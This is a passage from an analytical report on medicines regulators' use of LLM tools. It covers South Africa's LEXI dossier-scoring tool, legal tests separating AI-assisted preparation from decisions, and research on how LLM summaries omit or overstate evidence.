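The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) has taken part in a much more detailed evaluation of its tool. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2026) describes the backlog that led to the tool. When SAHPRA replaced an older agency in 2018, it inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications. Between 2011 and 2017, its predecessor took a median of 2,092 days, or nearly six years, to authorise a new product. More than 90% of new applications in African countries are for generics, which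 copy existing medicines and often use ingredients that regulators already know well.

SAHPRA first reduced the work without AI. An expert scored each important attribute of a product from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk), and reviewers then concentrated on the risky ones. The attributes included how well the active ingredient dissolves, how complicated the manufacturing is, and whether a trusted regulator had already assessed the product. A full review of manufacturing quality and of equivalence to the original medicine had taken a median of 272 days. In the pilot of the new method, reviewers finished within 68 days. Scoring still took an estimated two working days per dossier, so SAHPRA wanted a tool to do it.

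The tool, LEXI, scores each attribute separately. It converts the dossier into searchable text, finds the relevant sections by their standard codes and keywords, and retrieves the two passages that best match the question. It also uses outside records, such as European certificates for drug ingredients. An LLM then applies SAHPRA's scoring rules and produces a risk score, an explanation and references to the source. The model is a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that runs on SAHPRA's own computers, so confidential dossiers stay there.

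Scigenix, a South African software company, built LEXI with help from two SAHPRA assessors. It used 157 old dossiers for development and another 53 for an internal test, in which LEXI classified about 80% correctly. After revisions, the team tested it on 30 newer South African dossiers and 30 from the Botswana Medicines Regulatory Authority (BoMRA). For the South African dossiers, two assessors worked without seeing LEXI's scores and settled disagreements by discussion. Scigenix had no say in the reference answers or the pass mark. But people from both regulators and from Scigenix wrote the study, and they recommend further independent testing.

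LEXI agreed with the assessors on 55 of the 60 dossiers, or 91.7%. It identified 31 of the 32 high-risk dossiers and 24 of the 28 low-risk ones. Danks and colleagues write that LEXI can "process almost 92% of dossiers efficiently", which seems to restate this accuracy figure. They did not measure what share of SAHPRA's applications the tool handles, and LEXI is still a proof of concept. On the South African dossiers it scored 27 out of 30, exactly the 90% pass mark. With so few cases, its true accuracy there could plausibly be from about 74% to 98%.

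LEXI missed only one high-risk dossier, but it may be less safe than that suggests, because reviewers would also use its scores to decide which parts of a dossier to examine. Danks and colleagues report 900 scores for individual attributes, and their percentages imply that 28 were wrong. In at least ten of those, LEXI rated a high-risk attribute as low risk. Two concerned the therapeutic index, the margin between an effective dose and a harmful one. So even when LEXI labels a dossier correctly overall, its summary can direct the reviewer away from the attribute that most needs attention.

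The reported time saving also needs some care. Danks and colleagues compare 1.5 hours with LEXI to 16 hours by hand, a fall of about 91%, but the 16 hours is an estimate. They do not say whether the 1.5 hours includes an assessor checking the scores against the dossier. The figure also covers only the scoring, not the scientific review that follows. In the earlier pilot, people had already cut the review by some 200 days by deciding, before LEXI existed, to review low-risk attributes less closely.

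The Botswana results are encouraging because LEXI reached 28 out of 30 on dossiers from another country. However, Scigenix adapted the tool during the validation to handle applicants' less consistent file names there (one standard name appeared in 11 variants), so the results are not quite a test of an unchanged tool. LEXI might need similar changes to work as well in a third country.

Danks and colleagues did not formally test whether LEXI gives the same answer twice. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, repeatedly sent identical requests to 14 commercial LLM services. All 14 gave different assessments for at least one request, and in 12 of them the label changed, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Suzuki works for a company that has built an alternative, but he also found that whether the same open model gave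 repeatable answers depended on how its operator ran it. SAHPRA controls its own copy of the model, so it has a better chance of fixing any inconsistency than a customer of an online service.

Danks and colleagues respond to most of these concerns by saying that expert assessors keep oversight and the regulator makes the final decision. They also propose a separate calculator for attributes that involve arithmetic, which the LLM handled badly, and a procedure for escalating dossiers that might be high risk. SAHPRA does not yet have monitoring for declining accuracy, a procedure for incidents or a systematic check for bias. The escalation procedure seems the most urgent, because an assessor who trusts a mistakenly low score has little reason to open the section where the mistake would be visible.

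### What the agencies permit, and what "support" means

The table uses the agencies' published descriptions. "Unstated" means those descriptions don't settle the point, though staff may well have internal instructions that do.

| Agency | Permitted or on trial | Restricted | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Searching precedents and comparing documents; in 2025 pilots, ranking safety signals and adjudicating adverse reactions | Unchecked use of LLM outputs; confidential data in models the agency does not control | Which scientific judgements staff must make without a tool |
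| Swedish Medical Products Agency | Searching, answering regulatory questions, sorting side-effect reports, comparing molecules | The same general limits, through the European principles | How much attention unflagged reports receive |
| Fimea (Finland) | Searching documents and drafting answers | Using the LLM's answer as the reference | How staff should look for documents the search missed |
| SAHPRA (South Africa) | Scoring the risk of generic medicines, as a proof of concept | Final decisions, which stay with the regulator | How closely assessors must check attributes scored as low risk |
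| BoMRA (Botswana) | The same scoring, tested on 30 dossiers | The same | Whether it will use the tool in routine work |

These agencies often describe their tools as "support", but the word covers very different amounts of influence. EMA says that Scientific Explorer "supports decision-making" by retrieving precedents. If it made a mistake, the assessor would be missing a useful comparison, and an assessor who dislikes the results can search again. LEXI is also a "decision-support tool", but its scores would help determine which parts of a dossier receive a thorough review, so a mistake might mean that the assessor does not examine a manufacturing risk at all.

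Other descriptions are just as broad, covering both administrative and evaluative uses. EMA's *Multi-annual artificial intelligence workplan* lists "data analysis to inform decision-making" among the uses of AI, which could mean charting sales figures or estimating a drug's effect. According to Danks and colleagues, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is turning to AI to help it deliver "time-critical decisions". AI could speed up those decisions by routing files faster or by writing the first assessment.

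Sources also describe LEXI in different ways. Danks and colleagues count triage among the "administrative tasks" that algorithms can take over, while SAHPRA calls LEXI an "Assisted Structured Assessment Tool". EMA's 2025 report mentions a tool with almost the same name, probably LEXI, that regulators had discussed internationally for "reviewing the quality" of generic applications. Under the tests in section 1, LEXI's work is mixed. It looks up whether an ingredient has a valid European certificate, which is administrative because anyone can check the answer. It also rates the complexity of a manufacturing process, which is closer to evaluation, and it got that rating wrong for 6 of the 60 dossiers.

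## How does the law separate preparing a decision from making it?

Long before AI, senior officials signed decisions that their staff had prepared. US courts allow staff to do nearly all of the preparation, as long as the deciding official has considered the evidence, but they rarely let anyone question that official about how much of it he or she read. Newer rules in Europe and the United States classify software by the kind of task it performs or by how much a decision depends on its output. Of the three tests below, only the one from a US budget-office memorandum covers the approval of medicines and other products. Product regulators can use the two European tests only as models.

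### The stockyard cases

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture lowered the fees that firms could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his employees. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument, but the Secretary made the findings and signed the order.

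In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear," meaning that the official must "consider and appraise the evidence" behind the findings. The Secretary of Agriculture did not have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take it, the lawyers could argue in writing, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse the record. The Court left open whether the Secretary could delegate the whole decision, but if he could, the assistant who heard the case would also have had to make the order. The Court objected to one official considering the evidence and another, who had considered none of it, making the findings.

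Hughes tied the rule to courts' deference to agencies. A court treats an agency's factual findings as conclusive if the agency stays within its powers, because it assumes that the official who made the findings studied the evidence and reached the conclusions he thought it justified. If that official did not study the evidence, the court has no reason to defer.

The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court two years later, now with the Secretary's testimony. The record held about 10,000 pages of oral evidence and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. The Secretary had dipped into it from time to time, read the firms' briefs at home, and discussed the case with his staff. He then changed a few of the rates and signed 180 findings that the department's Bureau of Animal Industry had drafted. He said the order represented his "own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".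 The Court was willing to assume that he understood the evidence well enough. It faulted the procedure because the bureau had also argued the government's side, and the firms had no chance to see and answer its findings before he issued the order.

The Secretary then set fees for the disputed years again, and at the next trial the firms' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that this questioning should never have happened. Justice Frankfurter compared it to questioning a judge about how he reached a verdict, which he said would destroy judicial responsibility. He also wrote that the work Congress had given the Secretary required deciding which of the firms' costs the public ought to bear, so setting a fair fee was not "a mathematical problem" or a bookkeeper's task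 of copying items into a ledger.

The Morgan rulings therefore impose a duty that outsiders can rarely enforce, because they cannot ask the official what he read and have to infer it from the documents. In his 1941 dissent, Justice Roberts pointed out that the new findings repeated the old cost figures almost without exception, to the fourth decimal place, although the livestock market had changed. He thought it plain that the Secretary had not considered the changes, but the majority concluded from the same record that he had. Anyone who compares an AI draft with a reviewer's final text will face the same difficulty, since identical wording may mean that the reviewer checked the draft and agreed with it or never checked it.

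An LLM that searches a dossier and summarises the results does roughly what the bureau's staff did for the Secretary, but two differences might matter to a court. First, the Secretary could ask the staff why they preferred one cost estimate to another, whereas an LLM's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Second, the Court spoke of *competent* subordinates. An agency can point to a toxicologist's training and record, but it can show that a tool is competent only by measuring its mistakes, and the FDA has not published an error rate for Elsa. Still, Hughes was giving examples of acceptable help rather than a complete list, and few people would argue that statistical software makes a decision unlawful. The more natural reading is that officials may rely on AI to sift evidence as long as they still appraise that evidence.

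The 1936 rule is also limited because it rests on the words "full hearing" in the livestock statute. The Court distinguished such trial-like proceedings from ordinary executive action. A routine drug approval involves no hearing of that kind, so the Morgan cases apply to it only by analogy. They are more directly relevant to a contested refusal, because US drug law offers the company a hearing before the FDA formally rejects its application.

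### What written reasons add

If nobody may question the official, courts have to rely more on the written decision. In 1936, the U.S. Supreme Court had already required the Secretary's findings to include the basic facts needed to support his order. Later rulings broadened this duty. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Court held that judges must assess a decision on the grounds the agency gave for it, not on better ones its lawyers think of afterwards. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice, and that a court may overturn a decision that ignored an important aspect of the problem.

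Officials who properly explain a decision when they make it are also much less likely to have to testify about it later. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows an inquiry into an official's thinking after a strong showing of bad faith, and suggests that one may also be necessary when the agency made no formal findings.

This duty can make an LLM's omissions easier to find. Suppose that an LLM summarises the safety of the drug in section 1 but misses the fourth trial, which had most of the liver injuries. The reviewer repeats the summary's conclusion, and the division director approves the drug without a liver warning. If the written review states that three trials showed no excess of liver injuries, anyone who compares it with the dossier can see that there were four trials. Without written reasons, the omission would be almost impossible to find.

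However, somebody has to make the comparison. A company knows its own dossier better than anyone and has a strong motive to look for mistakes if the FDA refuses its drug. It has no such motive if the FDA approves the drug with too weak a warning, and patients don't have the dossier. Reasons therefore protect better against overly strict decisions than against overly lenient ones, which are the ones that injure people.

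An LLM can also write the reasons for a decision. The Morgan litigation offers little protection against this, since the Court did not object to the Secretary signing 180 findings that other people had written. A well-argued document proves that a person or an LLM could justify the decision, but not that the official went through that reasoning before signing.

### The European test based on the task

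The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices. The others are listed in Annex III, which covers biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The list does not include the approval of medicines, chemicals or foods. It would cover an agency's use of AI to screen job applicants, but not to summarise a drug's side effects. The high-risk duties do not yet apply even to the listed systems, because legislators have postponed them.

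The Act is still a useful model because Article 6(3) tries to separate preparation from decision. A system on the list escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The article describes four ways to qualify:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
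- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment

The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give examples of the exceptions to the high-risk classification. Sorting incoming documents and detecting duplicate applications are procedural tasks, while indexing, searching and translating files are preparatory. A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, even if it performs one of these tasks.

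The liver summary would probably count as preparatory, since it is meant to help a reviewer who has yet to assess the drug. But it also changed the outcome, because a reviewer who knew about the fourth trial would probably have recommended a warning. Lawyers could argue about which point matters more. Under the article, a system qualifies for the exception if it meets any one of the four conditions, which favours the developer. But the article's opening words about not materially influencing the outcome support a stricter reading, under which a preparatory tool loses the exception once it materially influences decisions. The stricter reading seems better suited to scientific work, where much of the judgement takes place during preparation, but the exception would then cover far fewer preparatory tasks.

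If the summary tool did count as high-risk, Article 14 would require its developers to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. For the liver summary, a good design might show the reviewer every trial in the dossier alongside those the tool had used. Otherwise, a reviewer who saw three genuine trials and a correct total would have no reason to override the summary. Even with a warning on the screen, reviewers might not use their power to override in practice.

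### The European test based on reliance

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether calculating a credit score can itself count as making a decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. EU data-protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

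The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to the borrower, and the lender, which would have to give her an explanation, would not know how the score was produced.

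This rule protects individuals whose personal data is processed, so a drug company cannot invoke it over a drug application. If the rule did apply, the liver summary could count as the decision on whether the label needs a liver warning, since the reviewer and the director both relied on it. The summary would be harder to treat as the decision to approve the drug, because approval also depended on the evidence of benefit, the manufacturing data and the other risks.

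An agency that wanted to apply this standard voluntarily could count how often reviewers reach a different conclusion from the tool. A low count would not prove that reviewers defer to the tool, because they will also agree with a tool that is usually right. In the South African test of LEXI, the assessors scored the local dossiers without seeing the tool's scores, so their agreement with it is some evidence of its accuracy. When reviewers have already read a tool's answer, their agreement could come from its accuracy, their deference, or both.

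### The American "principal basis" test

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers US regulators' own use of AI, including in product approvals. This memorandum, M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several interests, including human health and safety. It applies to independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as well as to agencies within ordinary departments, such as the FDA. It creates no rights for the public, so a company could not rely on the memorandum itself to challenge a refusal.

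The White House still listed the memorandum in July 2026 and showed no replacement. Yeni Safak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence" also called for a federal definition of the term. Such a definition need not change which tools the memorandum covers, because the memorandum takes its definition of AI from a 2018 statute, which an executive order cannot amend.

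A program that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the memorandum, so a conventional check that a drug application uses the required electronic format would not count. An agency has to classify each function of an AI tool separately, so Elsa as a whole is neither high-impact nor exempt. Using it to draft a meeting agenda clearly isn't high-impact, but using it to summarise liver injuries might be.

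OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. The list includes food safety mechanisms and the "transport, safety, design, development, or use of hazardous chemicals", which is close to what a chemicals regulator does. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Uses that are not listed can still be high-impact under the general definition. A summary of a drug's safety can qualify, for example, because approving a drug obviously affects health.

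Before an agency deploys a high-impact use, it must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review. It must then train the operators, monitor performance, arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected individuals a way to appeal. If it cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the function. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. Several of the FDA uses in section 2, such as the software that scans submissions for contradictions, began as pilots. The officer may also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

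Under OMB's memorandum, a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But AI can also form part of the process behind an important decision without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for that decision. An agency therefore has to work out how much the human contributes, and the memorandum does not explain how.

The fullest official answer concerns hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. OPM says that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently examines the "supporting data", assesses the reasoning behind the decision, and then adopts the work that the AI helped to produce. It adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. According to FedScoop's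 *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM told agencies that the exemption arises because the official's independent review and adoption "supply the decision's own justification". Allwork.Space, a workplace news site, reports that under the memo the AI would remain the principal basis if an official merely ratified its recommendation.

This is close to the 1936 rule, under which an official may use evidence that others have sifted but must appraise it and base the decision on that appraisal. OPM's reading gives a clear answer about the liver summary in the two extreme cases. If the reviewer studied all four trial reports and used the summary as an index, it was not a principal basis for leaving out the warning. The summary was a principal basis if she copied its conclusion without opening any of the reports.

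The difficult case lies between them. Suppose she opened the three reports cited in the summary, confirmed every number, and agreed with the conclusion, which followed logically from those reports. She still did not review all the data that bore on the drug's safety, because the tool had in effect chosen which data she saw. OPM's phrase "supporting data" could mean either the data behind the summary or all the data bearing on the drug's safety. Her review would be independent of the tool's search only under the broader meaning.

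The table shows how the three tests would apply to these possibilities if each test covered drug approvals. In every row, the decision is whether the label needs a liver warning.

| What the reviewer does | AI Act, Article 6(3) | SCHUFA | "Principal basis", as OPM reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all four reports and uses the summary as an index | Preparatory | Summary is not the decision | Not a principal basis |
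| Checks the summary against the three reports it cites | Preparatory by purpose, but it influenced the outcome | Summary is probably the decision | Depends on what "supporting data" includes |
| Adopts the summary without opening a report | The same as above | Summary is the decision | A principal basis |

An agency can apply the AI Act's task categories before anyone uses the tool, since they depend on its intended purpose. The other two tests depend on how reviewers use the output, which may vary between reviewers and get worse as a deadline approaches. An agency that classifies a summary tool under the American test has to predict this behaviour. If it predicts that reviewers will read carefully, the tool is not high-impact, and the duty to monitor it does not apply. The agency could then fail to notice that its staff had stopped reading carefully. Its chief AI officer can reclassify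 the tool at any time, but needs some evidence of a change.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raised a broader objection, telling FedScoop that a tool can significantly affect an outcome without being classed as high-impact, and that agencies often reason that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision. He found it most striking that OPM would generally exempt AI that assesses individual job applicants, summarises their files and recommends what to do about them. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, defended the memo as a correction for "overly cautious" agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

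Both sides agree that high-impact status requires safeguards but does not prohibit a tool. That weakens the case for reading the definition narrowly, at least for drug safety, where an undetected error can injure many people and an agency would want to test the tool anyway. The case is stronger for minor tools, because an agency that has to write an impact assessment for each of them may give less attention to the few that matter. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The health department, which includes the FDA, reported the most. Agencies also varied substantially in how many of their uses they called high-impact. Some of this variation must reflect differences in their work, but because the definition is so open to interpretation, some probably reflects differences in how they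 read it.

### Australia's computer-made decisions

Australian law goes further and lets software make some regulatory decisions. Under section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, the head of the health department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions that the Act assigns to that office. The law treats the program's decision as the official's own, so no one has to claim that a person considered the file, and the official remains answerable for the result.

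This works well for low-risk products such as many vitamins and herbal remedies. A company certifies that its product contains only permitted ingredients and meets the other conditions, and the regulator lists it without first evaluating whether it works. A program can confirm that the form is complete and that each ingredient is on the permitted list. The listing has legal force, but the work behind it is administrative in the sense used in section 1, because a person could check every step against a rule. The liver summary has no legal force, but writing it is evaluative work. A law that reserved only final decisions for people would therefore forbid automating the listing, which is harmless, while allowing automation of the summary, which is risky.

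The wording of section 7C covers more than simple listings, and on that wording alone a program could approve a new prescription medicine. However, the Act requires the regulator to evaluate whether the company has satisfactorily established the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. It is much less certain that a court would accept a program's output as that evaluation.

Where no such provision applies, an Australian court may find that an automated letter contains no decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered information into a template, and a computer produced a letter offering a taxpayer a lump-sum settlement that appeared to include the interest he owed. He paid the lump sum on time. The tax office later demanded the interest, saying it had never decided to waive it. Two of the three appeal judges agreed with the tax office. They held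 that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the official had never reached a conclusion about the interest.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, argued that the legal concept of a decision has to keep up with the way agencies now work, and that an agency should not be able to disown what it has told someone because no person reached the conclusion in its letter. His concern would apply equally to a company that built a factory after receiving an automated approval. For the decisions it covers, section 7C protects against an agency disowning them, because it attributes the program's decision to the official.

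The majority's test in *Pintarich* would do little to keep scientific judgement with people. The division director who read the flawed liver summary concluded that the drug needed no warning and signed the approval. She made a decision under that test because she went through a mental process and expressed its result, although neither she nor the reviewer had seen the trial that mattered most. The 1936 rule would also require a court to consider whether she had appraised the evidence, but the 1941 ruling would usually stop anyone from asking her.

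## When does sorting or summarising become a judgement?

Every sentence in the liver summary in section 4 was true, yet the summary led the agency to approve a drug without a necessary warning. Anyone who shortens a document must decide what the reader doesn't need. This is easy for an invoice, but shortening a drug's safety record requires judging which harms matter, often before anyone has formally assessed them.

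### One set of reports, several accurate summaries

In an invented example, a regulator has received 600 reports of suspected side effects from a new arthritis drug, each describing one event. There are 270 headaches, 180 cases of nausea, 90 of dizziness, 56 rashes and 4 liver injuries that put patients in hospital. An assessor asks an LLM to summarise the reports, leaving out any event that makes up less than 1% of them. The liver injuries make up 0.7%, so the LLM omits them. It writes that the most common events were headache (45%), nausea (30%), dizziness (15%) and rash (9%), and that the great majority were mild. All of this is true, and the assessor concludes that the drug is fairly safe.

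The four liver injuries should have worried her more than the 270 headaches. Suppose 40,000 people took the drug for a year, and 1 person in 100,000 suffers such an injury each year without it. The regulator would then expect 0.4 cases, and the probability of seeing four or more by chance would be less than 1 in 1,000. Headaches are so common that 270 reports from 40,000 people may have nothing to do with the drug. As with the 24-week rule in section 1, checking the output against the instruction would not reveal the problem.

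The choice of what to read can have the same effect as a frequency cut-off. With published studies, the usual shortcut is to read only the abstract. *Less is More* (2026), a paper on training data for summarising software, cites studies in which abstracts reported harms incompletely or drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supported. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, an LLM usually read a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The test covered only one LLM and a few journals from one publisher. Still, an agency tool without access to the full articles would have to rely on abstracts, and its list of sources would look the same as if it had read the articles in full.

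A tool can also omit details from a document it has read. Suppose one of the four patients recovered after stopping the drug, then took it again and fell ill again. This would be strong evidence that the drug caused the injury, and a summary that mentioned four liver injuries without this detail would be accurate but much less alarming. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 LLM summaries of patients' records. They complained of missing information 46 times and of hallucinated or wrong information 5 times. The real difference may be larger, because readers notice a false statement more easily than an absent one. One summary left out that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it was based on. The tool used a GPT-4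 model from March 2023 that could take in only a few notes at once, so newer tools may well omit less.

LLM summaries can look better when their sentences are checked individually. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators compared 223 LLM-written statements about the contributions of machine-learning papers with the papers. They found 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. This is a good result, but it does not show whether the LLM missed a paper's most important contribution.

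Grouping unlike cases can hide a problem even when no case is left out. If the summary of the arthritis drug combines nausea and four liver injuries into 184 "digestive complaints", 98% of them can truthfully be described as mild. Splitting similar cases can also hide a problem. If doctors reported the four injuries as hepatitis, jaundice, liver failure and raised liver enzymes, a table with one row per term shows four events that happened once each. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide that they belong together.

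A summary generalises when it drops the limits of a study. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial report concluded that two specified weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide was an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the report's concluding sentence. The accuracy of such a summary is debatable, because "effective" is vague enough to be true of some patients and misleading about others.

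The order of a summary affects how much attention each item gets. If the LLM sorts the arthritis reports by frequency, the liver injuries come last, and if it sorts them by severity, they come first. An assessor who reads to the end learns the same facts from either list, but one who is short of time may stop after the headaches and miss the liver injuries if the list is sorted by frequency.

The words used to describe a finding can also affect what an assessor does next. Four liver injuries among 40,000 patients could accurately be described as "rare" or as "ten times the expected number". An assessor who reads the first description will probably move on, while one who reads the second will probably ask for the case files. A physician in the study by Kahl and colleagues reported that a summary called a narrowed valve moderate when the heart clinic's note had called it severe. That was an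 error rather than a choice of emphasis, but one wrong word might have led the doctor to choose the wrong treatment even if the rest of the sentence was correct.

Triage requires a threshold, and choosing one involves a judgement even if the tool's scores are good. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model scores 1,000 reports for probable seriousness and that 20 are in fact serious. With a strict threshold, staff read 50 reports and find 14 of the serious ones. With a looser threshold, they read 300 and find 19. At ten minutes per report, finding the five extra cases takes about 42 more hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a case and on what else staff could do with the time. This is another example of inductive risk, like the choice between dose models in section 1. The Swedish tool that flags side-effect reports and the FDA's selection of low-risk facilities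 presumably both need such a threshold.

Sorting or summarising therefore becomes a judgement when someone has to decide what matters and no written rule settles it. That judgement influences the agency's decision when a reader relies on the result instead of the source. Better instructions can make part of the work administrative again. An instruction to "list every event that led to hospital admission or death, however rare" would have kept the four liver injuries, and a clerk could check the result against the report forms. But a specialist has to write that instruction, and it would still miss a patient with early signs of liver damage who never went to hospital.

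### How often would a summary lose something important?

Suppose that a dossier contains 50 facts, any one of which could change the decision, and that an LLM has a 2% chance of omitting each from its summary. If the omissions are independent, the chance that the summary includes all 50 facts is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so it omits at least one about 64% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the chance of omitting each fact would have to fall to about 0.1%.

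Independence means that losing one fact doesn't change the chance of losing another. In practice, omissions probably cluster, because a tool that can't read a badly scanned report will lose everything in it. Suppose the 50 facts come from five reports of ten facts each, and the tool has a 2% chance of missing each report entirely but otherwise captures all of it. Then only about 10% of summaries lose anything, but each of those loses at least ten facts. The average loss is still one fact per summary. Clustering makes flawed summaries rarer, and perhaps easier to spot, since a reviewer is more likely to notice a missing report than a missing detail.

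The 2% is an assumption, and no regulator has published a figure for its own tool. Kahl and colleagues cite a study of 450 clinical notes in which LLMs had an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%, although that study may have counted facts differently. Most omissions also matter less than the example assumes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two older GPT models on 100 hospital visits and found that the models were prone to omitting clinically relevant information, but that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

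### Experiments on summaries of research

To measure generalisation, Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries that ten LLMs had written of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people instead of a specific or quantified group, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its original.

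Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary of each, the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion was 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. The increase for Claude fell just short of statistical significance, and they recommend Claude models for this kind of work, but a doubling is still a reason for caution.

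Telling the LLMs not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them produce more generalised conclusions. ChatGPT-4o, for example, went from 65 to 80, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is, helped more. At zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

These figures measure changes in wording, not all of which are harmful. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified by other evidence. Changing "coffee did not cause more extra heartbeats" to "coffee does not cause more" counts as a generalisation, and so does the sentence about dulaglutide, but a regulator would worry much more about the dulaglutide sentence.

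The models in that study are now old. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven newer systems that search for documents and write reports with citations. It calls a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and the conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. One LLM agent searches the cited documents for support, and another searches for qualifications and contrary findings. An LLM judge then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where a score of 3 or more means the claim is materially misleading.

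The table gives the results on the largest of their four sets of questions, with 404 to 445 claims per system.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
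| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The true shares could be well below these figures. When two people scored 73 of the claims by the same rules, they gave the same score to only 58% of them, and one of the two agreed with 62% of the judge's verdicts that a claim was materially misleading. The printed examples are mostly about machine learning, so the rates may differ for drug dossiers. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages, and the large gaps between systems suggest that an agency's choice of model matters.

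Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns, each of which could occur in a drug review. In "unsupported composition", the system combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. For example, an LLM might read that a drug is safe with alcohol and safe with a blood thinner, and write that patients can take all three together. "Scope expansion" is the generalisation that Peters and Chin-Yee measured. In "premature closure", the system uses final-sounding language, such as "definitively proves", about a question that is still open.

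The misleading claims seem to arise partly because the systems read so little. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and worked mostly from search extracts, while Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers gave both models the full text of those documents and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of materially misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The full text or the instructions alone helped much less. A regulator's tool that drafts answers from retrieved passages, as Elsa does, might have the same weakness, because an important qualification may be on a page the search did not return. Giving the model whole reports would be a sensible precaution, although a quarter of Sonnet 5's claims were still materially misleading with both the full text and the instructions.

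### Asking the same question again

For the test of repeated requests from section 3, Suzuki built 70 prompts from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters. He used each prompt to ask whether a document met a stated requirement, and sent it five times on each of two days.

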